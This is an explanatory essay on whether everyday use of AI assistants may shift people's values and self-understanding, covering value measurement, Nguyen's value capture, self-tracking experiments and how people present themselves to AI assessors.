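# How using AI systems may change human values and self-understanding

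## What values and preferences are, and how they are measured

Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study whether people who use AI systems for advice, writing and planning come to want different things and see themselves differently. This question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, because, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out, most alignment work treats people's preferences as fixed.

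Suppose a woman starts using an AI assistant every day to sort her errands and, on Fridays, to plan her weekend. At first she calls a weekend good if she has seen her sister and lost track of the time. A year later, she reviews her finished tasks on Sunday evening, and an afternoon that produced nothing bothers her. Did the assistant change what she values, or would a new job have done the same? What does it mean to align the assistant with her wishes now? It serves her wish for full weekends very well, but if it helped produce that wish, aligning it with her looks circular.

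### Preferences, values and self-understanding

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, as shown in a choice, a rating or a statement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a ranking can represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgment, and that none of these explains why the person ranks the options that way. For example, a woman who prefers clearing out the garage to taking a walk may love order, or she may dread having unfinished chores on Sunday evening.

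A value is something a person considers important across many situations and uses to judge particular options. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) explains that this breadth separates values from attitudes and norms, which concern specific actions or situations. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, people build preferences from their values. They evaluate the options by several concepts, such as kindness and health, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. Sometimes the weighing fails, and a person choosing between a free country where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equal.

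Value priorities are the relative importance a person gives to different values at a given moment. Two people who both care about family and success can respond differently to the same job offer because they rank those values differently.

Self-understanding is a person's picture of what they are like and what it is to be human. Kanwal and Tran describe a related layer of preference that they call identity, which consists of a person's lasting commitments to act in line with who they think they are. The woman's self-understanding would change if she began to think of herself as a lazy person, or of rest as recharging a battery, though her values could stay the same.

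The worry about her weekends concerns machine-like norms, which are standards of optimization, efficiency and quantification that a person applies to their own life. The three standards often occur together, but they are separate.

- *Optimization* requires the best available option by some criterion. A man who compares forty restaurants before his mother's birthday dinner is optimizing. The alternative is what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which is taking an option that is good enough.
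- *Efficiency* requires the most result for the least time, money or effort. Playing a friend's voice messages at double speed is efficient.
- *Quantification* requires numbers, and lets them settle how well things went. A reader who judges her year by the count of books finished is quantifying it.

A man who wastes an evening comparing forty restaurants has optimized his choice but used his time inefficiently. A person can also count books out of curiosity, without wanting to read more of them.

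### Schwartz's circle of values

Most psychologists who measure values use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, who defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His original 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of motives into nineteen values, arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and values far apart tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation are close together and far from conformity, because someone who defies an authority acts on the first two and against the third. Schwartz has compared the circle to a colour wheel, since the motives shade into one another and where to draw the boundaries is partly the researcher's decision.

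The nineteen values fall into four higher-order groups.

| Group | Common motive | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | readiness for new ideas, actions and experiences | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | pursuit of one's own interests | achievement, power over people, power over resources, face (keeping one's public image) |
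| Conservation | self-restraint, order, avoiding change | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, avoiding upset to others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | going beyond one's own interests for the sake of others | caring for one's own group, being dependable to it, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance |

Hedonism, face and humility sit on the borders between groups, and researchers sometimes put them in a different group or leave them out. The circle is also divided into values with a personal focus, which concern outcomes for oneself, and values with a social focus, which concern outcomes for others and for institutions. Openness to change and self-enhancement are personal, while self-transcendence and conservation are social, except for personal security, a conservation value that Schwartz and colleagues place in the personal half.

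Researchers usually measure these values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits of a fictitious person, three for each value, and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen-value scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries, most of them students. They could distinguish all nineteen values, and the order around the circle was largely as predicted. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured fifteen of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

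Raw ratings do not yet show priorities. A person who rates every portrait 5 and one who rates every portrait 3 both rank no value above another. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from each of their scores. If the woman's score for achievement rises from 4 to 5 while her average stays at 4, achievement has gained priority. If her average has also risen to 5, its priority is unchanged and she is only giving higher ratings overall. Because the adjusted scores sum to roughly zero, a rise in one value lowers the adjusted scores of others, even when the person cares about them as much as before.

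From the adjusted group scores researchers can compute a single number for personal against social focus. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment on conversations with chatbots, use

$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{OC}+3\,\mathrm{SE}}{7}-\frac{5\,\mathrm{CO}+5\,\mathrm{ST}}{10},$$

where the letters stand for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and the weights are the numbers of values that count towards each group. Zero means equal weight on the two sides. Their formula puts the whole of conservation on the social side, personal security included, which departs a little from Schwartz's own drawing of the line.

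The nineteen values do not include efficiency, optimization or quantification. The closest is achievement, which Schwartz and colleagues define as success according to social standards. A woman who has come to judge her weekends by how much she gets done might therefore score higher on achievement. Or her score might stay the same even though achievement now means the number of tasks she finishes to her, a process that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. The PVQ-RR would not detect this second change.

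### Why values move over years and priorities within minutes

A person's general ordering of values usually changes slowly. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Respondents picked the most and the least important item from sets of five, a different method from the PVQ-RR. Across twenty values, the average correlation between the two occasions was 0.55, where 1 would mean everyone had kept exactly their place relative to the others. Values that a person ranked high were much more stable. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.92 near the top of the range of importance and 0.25 near the bottom. The people who stayed in the study had an average age of 54 and were older than those who dropped out, so younger adults' values may well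 be less stable.

Slow changes in values add up over decades. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed German peace activists over 18 years and a representative German sample over 26, and found that all four higher-order groups of values kept shifting until about the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. Schwartz, cited in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, names several possible causes of change in adults, including economic crises, physical ageing and events such as marriage or retirement. Any of these could happen during a year of using an AI assistant, and could account for a change in the user's values. A drift towards achievement, which is part of self-enhancement, would at least run against the usual change with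 age in the German data.

Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits, which are what matters to a person in general, from value states, which are what matters to them during a particular act. To measure value states, they prompted 374 people seven times a day for a week to report what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. A person who values kindness acts on it only when something in the situation activates that value. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) observe in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* that even a song or a film can make pleasure more important for the moment to someone who ranks it low. If that person filled out a questionnaire just then, they would probably rate pleasure higher than they otherwise would. The effect usually fades as the cue recedes.

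Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's values, and concluded that it can be done. Only two of the experiments measured values weeks or months later, so little is known about how long such changes last. Rahman and colleagues point to evidence that the values active at the moment of decision predict the choice best, so even a brief shift can matter. Brief shifts also make the timing of measurement important. If the woman fills in the PVQ-RR right after going through her Sunday list, her score for achievement may reflect the list more than the year.

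### Preferences that form in the asking

Decades of research on decisions, which Kanwal and Tran review, point to a deeper problem than timing. People often have no fully formed preference until someone asks for it. In classic experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its results as survival rates than as death rates, although the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, they tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when they didn't already have a strong preference.

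Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which limits how much the wording of a question can change them. Firm preferences also shift less easily than weak ones. Preferences are only partly constructed, to a degree that varies with the case, so it would be going too far to conclude that they are arbitrary.

Even on moral questions, people often give a different answer when asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse.

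In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants, 30 in one experiment and 82 in another, chose which of two fictitious patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the order on the screen shuffled. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the larger experiment gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, participants across the two experiments departed from their usual answer in 10 to 18% of cases, compared with roughly 40% if they had tossed a coin. Accidental choices explain little of this, because participants in the larger experiment were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

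Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people over three to five sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?* and found a similar rate, 6 to 20% depending on the pair. They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart, which random variation alone would not produce. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions, while others seemed only to fluctuate.

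No one in these three studies received advice from an AI system between answers. If an experimenter finds that 15% of users reversed a hard moral verdict after talking to a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot had any effect without a comparison group who answered twice and talked to no chatbot. The results also give reason to doubt that stable moral values govern people's judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if they did, people would at least judge the same case the same way twice.

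Developers build AI assistants partly out of answers like these. In training from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. The developer fits a second model to the comparisons, so that it predicts how highly people would rate any new response, and then adjusts the assistant to produce responses that score well. The second model supplies a reward function, a rule that turns what people want into a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the usual assumption behind it, which is that people choose the option with the higher reward more often, the more so the larger the gap. For two responses A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater picks A is

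$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent rater. A rater who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday thus counts as a noisy judge with one fixed taste, and the formula has no place for a change of mind. Increasingly, developers also train from written principles: they draw up a document that describes how the assistant should behave, and a model, in place of a human rater, judges responses against it. Human preferences still enter, through the people who write the document.

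### Five things "AI changed her values" could mean

The claim about the woman and her weekends can be true in some of the senses below and false in others, and each sense requires different evidence.

- *Strategic behaviour.* She acts differently because she thinks the system rewards it, and cares about the same things as before. She enters a walk as "exercise, 40 minutes" so that the assistant will leave the slot alone. To detect this, a researcher has to see what she does when she believes that no system is assessing her.
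- *A changed verdict on one case.* After talking it over with the assistant she skips this Sunday's lunch with her sister. She may rank family against work just as she did, so the evidence has to include her priorities as well as the decision, and a comparison with the ordinary rate of wavering.
- *A temporary shift of priorities.* For an hour after a planning session achievement weighs more with her, and by Monday the effect has gone. A questionnaire straight afterwards and another one later would show this.
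- *A durable change of values.* Months on, in many kinds of situation and with the assistant switched off, she still judges her time by what it yields. Only repeated measurement over months or years can establish this, alongside similar people who did not use an assistant.
- *A change in a society's norms.* People around her come to expect a weekend to have something to show for it, and even a neighbour who has never used an assistant feels the need to account for hers. This can happen while most people privately value what they always did, if each believes that the others expect it. The evidence has to come from whole populations.

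Russo and colleagues think a temporary shift in values is more likely to become lasting if its cause acts gradually and repeatedly, and Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. An AI assistant that planned someone's weekends for a year would provide both the repetition and the occasions to act. But Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological mechanism remains unclear, and the longest follow-up among their 25 experiments was three months.

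## When a measurement replaces the value it stood for

The woman who reviews her finished tasks on Sunday evening may never have decided that a weekend should be productive. She started a list to fit more in, and at some point she began to judge the weekend by the list. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives a philosophical account of how this happens, starting with the example of a holiday.

A relative of Nguyen's had planned a European trip with two old friends and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They could see exactly how many steps they had left, but they had no such figure for what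 they lost by missing an evening with a friend.

### What counts as value capture

Nguyen's definition has three conditions:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully worked out.
2. The person's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardized or quantified one.
3. The explicit version, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that area of life.

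The word "unmodified" limits the definition to values that people adopt without adapting them. People often get their values from parents, friends and colleagues, and Nguyen doesn't object to that. A friend taught him to love jazz by explaining what thrilled her in a live improvisation, and he then slowly found out what moved him in the music. A Fitbit wearer can't adapt a step count in this way, because the manufacturer has fixed how the device counts. It is still capture if people consent to it, as when they buy a tracker hoping the numbers will get them moving and the numbers then come to dominate their decisions.

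His main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in the magazine *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. The schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving a poor local community. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. People who post in such discussions may care more about rank than other applicants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The schools also changed course, because those that dropped in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Their administrators had to pursue rank whatever they valued themselves.

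Capture can change a person's values or only how she applies them. Someone who chose a career for joy and now cares only about the money would describe her values differently than before. But an academic may still sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this second kind application capture and suspects that it is just as common as the first.

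Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* quotes at length from an interview in which Nguyen, discussing his book *The Score*, describes his own value capture. He took up philosophy because he loved questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments, became obsessed with moving up the rankings, and found himself writing philosophy that bored him.

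Nguyen uses his own boredom to explain why value capture does harm. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he holds that people learn which goals suit them by pursuing those goals for a while and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to move with control, and came home happy. A captured person doesn't make that adjustment, and so lives by a value that someone else designed for other purposes. The argument requires that people can read their own boredom and pleasure correctly, and that they would find something better if they searched, though Nguyen acknowledges that some climbers do flourish on the difficulty scale. It doesn't require that values come from within, or that choosing them freely is good in itself.

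### Proxies and gaming

A number can guide behaviour without replacing a value. In Nguyen's example, a man wants to feel less clumsy and stiff after too many hours at a laptop. This aim is too vague to use on a busy day, so he buys a Fitbit and aims at steps. After a few months he asks whether his body feels better, and then keeps, changes or drops the target. He is using steps as a proxy under reflective control, because he still judges the target by his original, richer aim.

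Someone who games a metric doesn't believe in it. A law school administrator may pursue a higher rank to attract donations while thinking the ranking formula is foolish. A job applicant who plays up her analytical side because she believes an AI is assessing her is doing much the same, as long as she doesn't come to see herself as more analytical.

If the woman's assistant stopped counting her finished tasks for a month, her reaction would suggest what the count meant to her. If it was a proxy, she would find another way to tell whether her weekends do her good. If she was gaming it, perhaps to impress a husband who shares the account, she would stop bothering. If she was captured, an uncounted weekend would feel wasted, and she might start her own tally. The test is imperfect, since habit alone could keep her counting. People also drift from one condition to another. Nguyen has heard many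 say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten about the larger goal.

### Why people favour clear metrics

Nguyen's explanation has a private part and a public part. The private part is that people tend to trust whatever is easy to take in, and numbers are familiar and easy. Clear goals are also pleasant. In a game, players know what they should be doing and how well they have done it. Adopting a metric brings some of that clarity into ordinary life, where goals are vague and often conflict.

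A metric makes it easy to justify oneself to other people. The woman can tell a colleague that she got eleven things done, and he understands at once. To explain why an idle afternoon with her sister was a good one, she would have to tell him a lot about her sister. The historian Theodore Porter, on whom Nguyen draws, gives the same reason for large institutions' preference for numbers. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only locals could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant office can keep records in acres, but people can no longer tell from the figure whether a family could live on the land.

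Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested whether people give more weight to information shown as numbers when making private choices. In one of their 21 preregistered experiments, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second. The effect also appeared in real donations and in a hiring task with money at stake, and it weakened when the researchers made the numbers harder to process.

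Participants do not seem to have concluded that the quantified feature mattered more. In a follow-up about restaurants, 72.4% called cost more important than travel time when they saw cost as a number, and 76.4% did so when they saw travel time as a number, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people can give a feature more weight in a decision when it is shown as a number without changing their stated priorities, which is how application capture would look in a single choice. But these were single choices, and no one checked whether making hundreds of them changes how people choose hotels, or decide how to spend a weekend, when the numbers are gone.

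### Value collapse

Nguyen also worries about what he calls value collapse, in which explicit values narrow a person's attention step by step until she no longer notices what those values leave out.

The replacement begins with the way values direct attention. In the summary of his Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture *Value Collapse*, Nguyen holds that values influence what people look at and how carefully. Someone who values curiosity, for example, notices it in others. Making a value explicit draws a sharper line between what gets attention and what doesn't. A student who vaguely wants a good education has reason to look into almost anything, but one who aims at a grade average knows what counts towards it and what doesn't.

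The explicit version of a value is nearly always incomplete, whether it is expressed in words or numbers. Another lecture summary, the University of Oslo's *C. Thi Nguyen*, gives mission statements, learning outcomes and attempts to quantify well-being as examples. An incomplete standard would do little harm if people kept correcting it, but to do that they have to notice what it omits, and they have stopped looking at those things. The student who no longer reads outside the syllabus has no experiences that might show her the grade average is missing something, so it seems to her a better measure than it is.

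When a measurement replaces the value it stood for, people become less able to notice mistakes and use them to improve on a first attempt. Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, calls this ability "error metabolism", a term she takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt. She observes that someone convinced that only Greek mythology is worth reading may never discover that he would have enjoyed magical realism.

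Value capture can happen without value collapse. The woman may judge her weekends by finished tasks and still miss her sister, which could lead her to change the standard. Under value collapse, she would no longer feel the cancelled lunch as a loss. No one knows how often people reach that point. Ammann says only that explicit values tend to narrow attention, and she allows that people might make values explicit while strengthening error correction in some other way.

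### AI and explicit criteria

Ammann argues that AI strengthens value collapse by optimizing harder for whatever criteria people have stated and by extending the practice of stating criteria to more areas of life.

Her example of the first is a company that uses AI to screen job applications. The company writes down what it wants, and the system is more reliable than a human recruiter both at finding applicants who fit and at passing over everyone else. Suppose 500 people apply and the system forwards 20. If the criteria undervalue people who have changed careers, the company never meets the ones who would have excelled, so it gets no evidence against its criteria. A recruiter who read all 500 applications might have noticed one and realized that the company wanted something it had not written down. As the company hands over more of the decision, it has fewer chances to learn that its criteria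 are incomplete.

To illustrate the second way, she imagines George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant optimizes for values he already has, or for making him more predictable, he is less likely to find something he would have learned to love. A badly chosen hobby matters less than a badly chosen employee, but the same assistant may also suggest books, holidays and people to meet.

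Her hiring argument works best for a system that scores applicants on fixed criteria. A language model that reads whole applications is not limited to them in the same way, and an employer could ask it which promising candidates the criteria would exclude. So whether AI weakens error correction in hiring depends a good deal on whether employers ask this and whether they sometimes interview low-scoring applicants to see whom they have been missing. A company under pressure to cut costs has little reason to do either. Human recruiters also overlook people, and one who is tired after reading hundreds of applications may learn nothing from the next.

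In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) questions the idea of stating values for a machine to optimize at all. She uses concepts from anthropology to identify three assumptions that AI developers make: that they can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the quantified values capture what matters, and that values are suitable optimization targets once defined precisely enough.

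She challenges the first assumption by drawing on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. In many societies a person who receives a gift must give something back, but not at once, because that would turn the gift into a transaction. An assistant that recorded only that people reciprocate dinners, and helped its user do so as fast as possible, would destroy the practice it was meant to support.

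Against the other two, she retells the history of German scientific forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters who wanted more timber planted trees at regular intervals and removed the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. The soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, but the damage became visible only after several generations. When a quantified value becomes a target, she argues, an optimizer finds the most efficient way to reach the number, which rarely preserves what the number stood for. She calls this Nguyen's value capture "operating at machine speed and civilizational scale".

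She also argues that optimization assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for instance, means responding rightly to danger, not taking the greatest possible risk. Her claim is true of targets that only count upwards, such as steps or finished tasks, but not of optimization in general, since a designer can write an objective that peaks at eight hours of sleep. The forestry comparison is also limited, because people, unlike forests, can object to a bad plan. It is most worrying if Nguyen is right about value collapse, because people would then gradually lose the ability to tell that they had something to object to.

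### What happens when people measure their own activities

Nguyen and Ammann mostly argue from examples. The best-known experiments on the subject are in Etkin's *The hidden cost of personal quantification* (2016). Etkin asked people to colour, walk or read, and varied whether they could see how much they had done. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes the six experiments.

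| Activity | Participants | Comparison | Result with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring shapes for 10 minutes | 105 | told the number finished, or not | more shapes, less creative colouring, less enjoyment |
| Walking for a day | 95 | pedometer with a visible or a covered display | more walking, less enjoyment |
| Walking, with checking optional for some | 100 | visible or covered display | more walking, less enjoyment, less happiness at the end of the day |
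| Reading for 8 minutes | 310 | page count or none, with reading described as fun, as useful or not at all | less enjoyment, except when described as useful |
| Reading for 8 minutes, then 2 more without a count | 236 | page count or none at first | less reading in the last 2 minutes |
| Reading for 8 minutes, then as long as they liked | 66 | could check the page count, or not | more pages, but less willingness to go on |

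In the third experiment, 71% of the people who were free to ignore their pedometer reported checking it regularly. In the fifth, Etkin asked some participants to remember an eight-digit number while they read. They read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction alone does not explain the loss of enjoyment. She concludes that measurement draws attention to output and makes a pleasant activity feel like work. The woman could therefore track her tax return with little loss of enjoyment, but lose more by tracking her walks.

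The experiments have weaknesses. The participants were students or paid online workers, and few people colour simple shapes for pleasure. In the first walking experiment, one group could choose whether to wear the pedometer and the other could not, so the groups differed in more than what they could see. Etkin also measured enjoyment, mood and output, not values. Participants who read stopped sooner once the counting was over, which is evidence against internalization, because someone who had adopted the page count as their own standard should have kept reading without it. The results show that measurement can make an activity less enjoyable within minutes or a day, but not whether months of measurement would change what a person considers important.

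No one seems to have directly replicated the six experiments, and later work on self-tracking has found more favourable results. In *Living by the numbers*, Pettinico and Milne (2017) found that the prospect of numerical feedback raised people's motivation in several areas of life, though age limited the effect. In *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, Jain, Pradhan and colleagues combined the results of 31 studies with 14,578 people. People who tracked themselves had slightly higher well-being, with an average correlation of 0.15.

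The studies behind that average disagree widely, and about 98% of the variation between their results is beyond what chance would produce. Hallam and colleagues found better mental health among people who monitored their steps, while Attie and Meyer-Waarden found lower well-being after people used sleep apps. In Jain and colleagues' statistical model, tracking had a direct link to well-being of 0.56 and an indirect link of −0.38 through worries about body image and lower self-esteem, for a total of 0.18. Correlations were also about 0.32 lower in student samples than in others, a gap twice the size of the average, and Etkin's first two experiments used students.

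This does not refute Etkin. Many of the combined studies were surveys, and people who feel well may be more inclined to keep tracking. General well-being also differs from enjoyment of the activity, since a man can enjoy his evening walk less because of the pedometer and still be better off from walking further.

*Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) combined surveys, experiments and web data, with 8,101 participants or observations in all, and found that people prefer to measure behaviours they consider important and within their control. So if measurement distorts values, it will often do so in the parts of life people care about most.

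### A sentence in place of a score

A chatbot can offer a person an explicit value without giving a score. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he can't decide whether to take a job in another city. He likes his colleagues, his mother is getting older, and he has felt restless since the spring. The chatbot replies that what he really cares about seems to be growth. He hadn't thought of it that way, but it sounds right to him.

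The man's case easily meets Nguyen's first two conditions, since his values are still unclear and something in his surroundings has presented a simplified version of them. That version doesn't have to be a number. Nguyen describes explicit values as typically, but not always, quantified, and he treats metrics as a starting point for studying other forms of capture. He also includes what he calls shortcuts, in which a person still working out what matters to him adopts a ready-made value and stops deliberating.

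Whether this is value capture then depends on the third condition, and so on what the man does with the sentence. He may answer that it isn't growth exactly, he is just afraid of being bored, and ask himself why. In that case the chatbot has done what Nguyen's friend did with jazz. But it would be value capture, even though no one has measured anything, if he took the job for the sake of growth, explained it to his mother in that word, and a year later used it to decide whether to see old friends, without ever having asked what he means by it.

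Some arguments against metrics don't apply to a chatbot's phrases. Chang and colleagues attribute the appeal of numbers to how easy they are to compare, but "growth" is no easier to compare than "loyalty". The man can also reinterpret the word or ask for a better one, while a Fitbit wearer can't do either with a step. Nguyen's objection to standardized values applies only if the chatbot offers similar phrases to many people in different situations. Each of them may then mistake a stock phrase for a personal insight. The man may soon remember the chatbot's sentence as his own thought, whereas a step count still looks like something that came from a device.

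### The case for metrics

Numbers can correct people when they deceive themselves. A man who believes he is always on his feet may learn from a tracker that he walks for twelve minutes a day. On Nguyen's account this isn't capture, because the man is using the metric as information. Some users in *Wellbeing in the Making*, a study of people's experiences with activity trackers, still found the figures rewarding after long use, and some connected them with visible changes in their health. But in *Older adults' experiences of using a wearable activity tracker*, an interview study from a 12-month trial, one woman whose health was declining found it depressing to see how little she now moved. In both cases the tracker corrected or confirmed a belief about how much someone was doing, but John and Shelley could not have learned from it whether the opera was worth the lost steps.

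People also use metrics to hold institutions to account. A law school that boasts of its graduates' careers should have to publish how many of them found work, and an applicant without lawyers in the family may depend on such figures more than anyone. Nguyen accepts that large institutions can't work without shared measures, and thinks precise common targets are worth their drawbacks for goals such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others in small communities or alone, so that no one needs a common standard for music or family life.

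Even useful targets have drawbacks. In a slightly fictionalized example, Nguyen describes humanities staff at his university agreeing to push for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but it was not on the list because no one could track it over the years. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments still became intensely concerned with their position, although no reward depended on it. The objection therefore justifies using metrics inside institutions, but it doesn't show that people will keep them there.

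A person who dislikes a metric can stop using it. Charitsis (2019), in *The quantification paradox*, notes that people abandon activity trackers at high rates and that even active users feel ambivalent about them. Long-term users in the focus groups of *The Use of Wearable Activity Trackers Among Older Adults* stressed their own motivation and treated the tracker as a secondary aid. These people seem to have stayed in control of the metric, so a step count does not usually replace the value it stood for.

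Someone can put a fitness tracker in a drawer and still feel that a day without ten thousand steps was a failure. She also needs a reason to put it away, and under value collapse she would have stopped noticing the things that could give her one. Metrics that other people use are even harder to drop. An applicant can ignore the law school rankings, but the firms she hopes will hire her may still read them.

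## Whether people adopt norms of efficiency and optimization from machines

Some researchers think people who deal with machines every day come to hold themselves to standards that machines meet easily, such as speed, consistency and measurable output. This claim is broader than the claim that a metric such as a step count can replace a value, because it doesn't depend on a device measuring what people do.

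### Adjustment, habit and internalization

Suppose the woman with the AI assistant notices that it schedules "run, 40 minutes" correctly but mishandles "go out if it's nice", so she starts writing her plans in the form that works. After a few months she does this without thinking, and plans visits to her sister in forty-minute blocks, though the assistant isn't involved in them. Eventually she gets impatient when her sister lingers over coffee, and annoyed with herself for having enjoyed it.

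The claim is that one of these changes leads to the next, and each of them needs its own evidence.

| Step | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | A person acts differently towards a machine because they expect a better result | People whom a researcher assigns at random to a machine or a human behave differently |
| Habit | The person keeps up the new behaviour without deciding to | The behaviour continues for a while after the machine has gone |
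| Internalization | The person adopts the standard as their own, so that it guides them even when nothing outside rewards it | The person applies the standard where no machine is involved, gives something up for it and feels that falling short is a failure |

Any of these steps can occur without the next. A cashier who tells every customer to have a nice day may accidentally say it to her husband without believing that conversations at home should follow a script.

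### How people present themselves to an AI assessor

There is good evidence that people change how they present themselves when they think an AI is assessing them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reported twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people under AI assessment stress their analytical traits and play down intuition and emotion.

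In one experiment, researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college. They told some that an AI would assess how they approached a task and others that a person would. The AI group rated their approach as more analytical than the other group did (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Four further experiments with 1,424 people found the same pattern, with differences of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations.

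The explanation seems to be a lay belief, an ordinary person's theory of how something works. Participants expected an AI to give analytical qualities more weight than a person would (5.79 versus 4.19). In the researchers' statistical model, this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference between the two groups in analytical approach.

They then ran two experiments to try to change the belief. Applicants for a research pool ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom). The table gives the median sums from these two experiments, from an earlier one without a third group, and from a later one on mixed assessment.

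| Participants | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 18 | 16 | none |
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20, with an AI assessor, after writing down why their expectations of it could be wrong |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21, with an AI assessor, after writing down why it might be able to focus on emotion and intuition |
| 2,370 | 20 | 18 | 19, with an AI in the early stages and a human making the final decision |

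The effect disappeared when people doubted their expectations, and it reversed when they thought about how an algorithm might assess emotion. So people adjust to what they believe a machine rewards, which may differ from what it handles well. In a survey of 1,421 job applicants, those who suspected an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), the company's hiring software doesn't use AI.

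These differences could affect who gets a job. In another experiment, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. Some had an AI assessor on one occasion and a human on the other. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 for analytical approach, 27% would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Goergen and colleagues chose that threshold as an illustration, though other thresholds gave similar patterns. Some of the 27% probably reflects ordinary variation in people's answers between the two occasions.

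The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. The researchers advertised a real event-planning job on the freelancing platform Upwork in two versions, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive to analytical, averaging 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human one. But the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were alike to begin with.

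### Why this is strategy

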